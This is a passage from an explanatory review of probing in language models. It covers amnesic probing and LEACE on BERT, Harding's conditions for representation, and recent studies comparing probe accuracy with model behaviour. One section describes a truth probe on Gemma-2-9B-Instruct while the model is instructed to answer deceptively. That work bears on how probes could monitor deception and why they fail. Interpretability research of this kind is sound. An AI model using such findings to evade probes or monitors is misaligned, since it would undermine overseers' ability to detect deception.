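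|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries far better than chance, but removing that information from BERT's last layer made word prediction very slightly better. At least in the last layer, then, a probe can read information that the network doesn't use to predict words. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. In a second version of the experiment, which masked the word BERT had to predict, removing phrase boundaries did the most damage in the middle layers.

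Elazar and colleagues also concluded more generally that probe accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss in word prediction is about −0.09. However, the loss was always larger when more directions were removed, and the number removed ranged from 22 to 738, so the losses may mostly reflect how much of the vector was left. Ranking the properties instead by how much more damage the targeted removal did than the random one gives a correlation with probe accuracy of about 0.58. Six properties are too few to establish either correlation. Elazar and colleagues warned against ranking the properties by importance because the removals differed so much in size.

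The evidence that BERT uses the property is better for parts of speech. With the word hidden, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags reduced accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In the sentences Elazar and colleagues read through, "and" had become "rotate" and "a" had become "final". A network without part-of-speech information should make mistakes of this kind. General damage would not obviously affect the small, closed classes of words more than others.

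### How much of the loss is due to the property

A random control shows whether the removed directions mattered more than others, but not whether they mattered because of the property. They may have encoded something correlated with it, as opinion correlated with length in the hotel reviews. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back as extra input and retrained the output layer. Word prediction recovered fully, to 97%, with the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% with grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also destroyed other information.

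This is unsurprising, because the method removes 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties and added two methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per label, which runs from the average vector of all other words to the average vector of the words with that label. LEACE is proven to leave no linear information about the property. Each cell gives BERT's accuracy in per cent after the targeted removal, then after an equally large random one.

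| Property | Original method | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In this rerun, the original method had to remove even more directions, and for two of the three properties, random removal did more damage than targeted removal. By the standard of Elazar and colleagues, this gives no evidence that BERT uses those two properties. With the gentler methods, targeted removal clearly hurt performance, while random removal had almost no effect. BERT therefore seems to use all three properties, but the loss for grammatical relations is 7 to 15 points, compared with 87 in the original experiment.

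The choice of removal method can also change the layer at which a property seems to matter most. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the method of the same name, removed part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time. Accuracy fell most at layer 11, while the older method had its largest effect at layer 6.

All three methods remove only what a linear probe can read, so non-linear traces may remain. Elazar and colleagues found signs of this in BERT. When they removed parts of speech from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual, so the later layers had made the property linearly readable again. A small drop in performance after a linear removal in an early layer may therefore understate how much the network relies on the property. This matters less at the last layer, because only a linear output layer follows it.

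### Removing a property or switching its value

In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues had found that an LSTM chose more correct verbs after they pushed its states along the gradient of a probe for grammatical number. Their finding is compatible with that of Elazar and colleagues, although Belinkov presents the two as contrary. The LSTM responded to a direction that a probe had found, whereas removing directions that other probes had found at BERT's last layer did no harm. A probe may therefore find information that the network uses, but the probe's accuracy does not show whether it has.

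The two studies used different kinds of intervention, which matters when weighing their results. Giulianelli and colleagues moved the state towards singular or plural, while Elazar and colleagues tried to remove all trace of the property they studied. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared both kinds on BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door" with the verb hidden. They checked each intervention with a separately trained set of probes. An intervention is complete if these probes then read the intended value for "boy", and selective if they still read "keys" as before. Canby and colleagues combined the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. For example, a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 give 0.45.

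No method did well in every layer, and removing a property was far less reliable than switching it to the opposite value. One reason may be that a state with no grammatical number is unlike any the later layers received in training, whereas a state switched to plural resembles many ordinary ones. The more reliable methods also had larger effects on BERT's verb predictions.

This somewhat supports the 2018 result, because three of the methods that switched the value also followed a probe's gradient. But the check is limited, because Canby and colleagues used additional probes to judge completeness and selectivity, and they looked for side effects on only one other property, the number of the intervening noun. Giulianelli and colleagues did not look for side effects on any other named property, although the probabilities of most other words hardly changed.

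### When a state represents a property

Researchers often describe a successful test by saying that the network "represents" number or tense. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, drew on the philosophy of cognitive science to work out what this claim requires. Harding proposed three conditions:

- Information: the network's states carry information about the property.
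- Use: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: a state can be wrong about the property for a particular input.

A successful probe is enough to establish the information condition. Testing the use condition requires reducing the information about the property, leaving the rest of the state unchanged, and checking whether the output gets worse in the expected way. For example, if BERT has to fill in the verb in "The man with the children waves at us", removing information about number should make it give "waves" and "wave" roughly equal probability. A shift toward "waved" would also change the output, but it would not be evidence that BERT had used number.

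Harding treats probes as stand-ins for the later layers, because nobody knows in advance how those layers use the information. The intervention should make every plausible probe for the property less certain, and hardly change the predictions of probes for other properties. Iterative nullspace projection falls short of this ideal because it considers only linear probes and doesn't protect other properties. It also removes more than necessary, leaving the probes with no information when a partial reduction would do. Gradient methods such as that of Giulianelli and colleagues rely on a single probe and don't protect other properties either. To protect them, Harding suggests adding a penalty to the error whenever the change would alter the predictions of other probes.

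The misrepresentation condition is meant to explain failures. For example, BERT might wrongly classify "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, researchers can change BERT's internal state so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, then check whether BERT now classifies the sentence as grammatical. The 2018 experiment on the LSTM's verbs came close to such a test.

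Not all philosophers accept the third condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions close to Harding's first two but omits misrepresentation, on the ground that a representation by itself explains neither success nor failure. The dispute matters little for the experiments described here, because probe accuracy alone does not satisfy the use condition.

Correlated properties are a harder problem. Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of two properties a network represents if no intervention can change the information about one without changing the information about the other. In the invented hotel example, one could separate the properties by writing short complaints and long favourable reviews, then checking whether the first number follows length or sentiment. Suitable sentences may be much harder to find for two grammatical properties that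 nearly always occur together.

### Probe accuracy and behaviour in larger language models

If syntax probes measure what models use, models with better probe scores should also be better at grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 language models with up to 8 billion weights. They trained probes to recover which words in a sentence depend on each other. They then checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. Across the models, scores on the best-known type of probe accounted for about 5% of the variation in grammatical accuracy, which was not statistically significant. For subject-verb agreement, the relation was slightly negative.

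With 32 models, the comparison could miss a weak relation. It also involves no intervention, so it shows only that a model's ranking on these probes poorly predicts its grammatical performance.

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) compared what a linear probe could read from a model's states with the model's own answers about the same sentences. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who is to leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", it is John. On sentences of the second kind, a small Qwen3 model answered only 25% of questions correctly, while the probe got 90% right. Chance is 50%, so the model was systematically choosing the nearer noun. A version with 14 billion weights chose the right paraphrase 58% of the time, compared with 100% for the probe.

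The study used only 24 sentences of this kind, in three languages. The probe scores are the best over all layers and several combinations of words, which inflates them, but a gap of 65 points is hard to explain by selection alone. The probe could read who was to leave, but the model's answers mostly did not reflect it. The model may not use this information at all, or it may use it but give more weight to the nearer noun.

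Telling such cases apart requires changing the model's states. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using a linear probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was instructed to answer deceptively and replied "True" or "False" to factual statements. The study used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, which are learned directions. This network rewrites each state as a sum of a few of them. The dot product **w**·**d** of the probe's weights **w** and a feature's direction **d** measures how much the probe relies on that feature for a given level of activity. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by this measure and, separately, by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False".

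The two rankings had little in common. Of the top 100 features in each, 12 were the same, although chance alone would give fewer than one. Tiwari and colleagues then removed features from the state and counted how many answers changed:

| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13 to 27%, depending on the number removed |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

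Removing the features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's output by 24%, compared with 5% for removing the shared features. The probe therefore relied heavily on features that had little effect on the answer.

Some of this contrast was to be expected, because Tiwari and colleagues had selected the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. When they ranked the features on half the data and tested on the other half, the gap was much smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%. Removing the features that only the probe ranked highly still changed several times as many answers as removing random ones. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features by how active they were as well as by their alignment with the probe, removing them changed 17.6% of answers. A probe can help to find features that affect the answer, but its weights alone are a poor guide.

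The direction of the changes is also a problem. In one set of 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues explain that these features supply evidence for "True", so removing them favors "False". By Harding's standard, however, a model that has lost information about truth should become less certain, and this one's answers stayed confident. The removal may only have made the model more likely to answer "False".

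Other directions found by training do have a specific effect. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) pushed the states of six language models along a direction that predicted whether their answers were correct. In Qwen2-7B, pushing strongly one way or the other along this direction gave results 9.1 percentage points apart on questions not used to find it. In all six models, the learned direction had a larger effect than the control directions.

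Accuracy alone does not identify such a direction. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) sorted a model's failures on medical questions into three types using two sets of directions, one taken from a probe's weights and the other from contrasting examples. Each set classified about 51% of the failures correctly, compared with 35% for a random control, but the cosine similarity between the two sets was only 0.23 to 0.54. The accuracy scores therefore could not tell someone which set to try for changing the model's behaviour.

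### Relative claims and properties chosen in advance

Belinkov's review of probing cites mixed evidence on whether networks use what probes can read. In one study, models tended to base their predictions on properties that were easier to extract, as measured by code length. In another, the layers with high probing scores were often not the ones that mattered when researchers fine-tuned the model on the same task. Belinkov concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a representation "seem difficult to make", while relative ones are defensible with good controls. For example, researchers can show that a given probe extracts tense more easily from one encoder than from another, but they have to intervene on an encoder to show that it uses tense.

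Belinkov also points out that researchers have to choose the property before the experiment begins. In practice, this limits them to properties that they already expect to matter and that have labelled data, often only in English. Hupkes and colleagues, for example, compared two strategies for arithmetic because those were the two they had thought of. If a network relies on a distinction that nobody has named, no probe will test for it, and a probe for a familiar property that overlaps with it may score well and seem to explain the network's behaviour.

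*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that interventions based on probes have the same limitation. An experimenter has to name both the property to change and the properties that should stay the same. Belinkov mentions one attempt to relax this requirement, in which researchers let a probe form its own categories while it learned a broader distinction. The probe recovered known categories, such as whether a word refers to a person, and others that standard data sets do not label. Sparse autoencoders also find features without labels, but Tiwari and colleagues still had to choose truth as the property, and a "True" or "False" answer as the behaviour, before they could test which features mattered.
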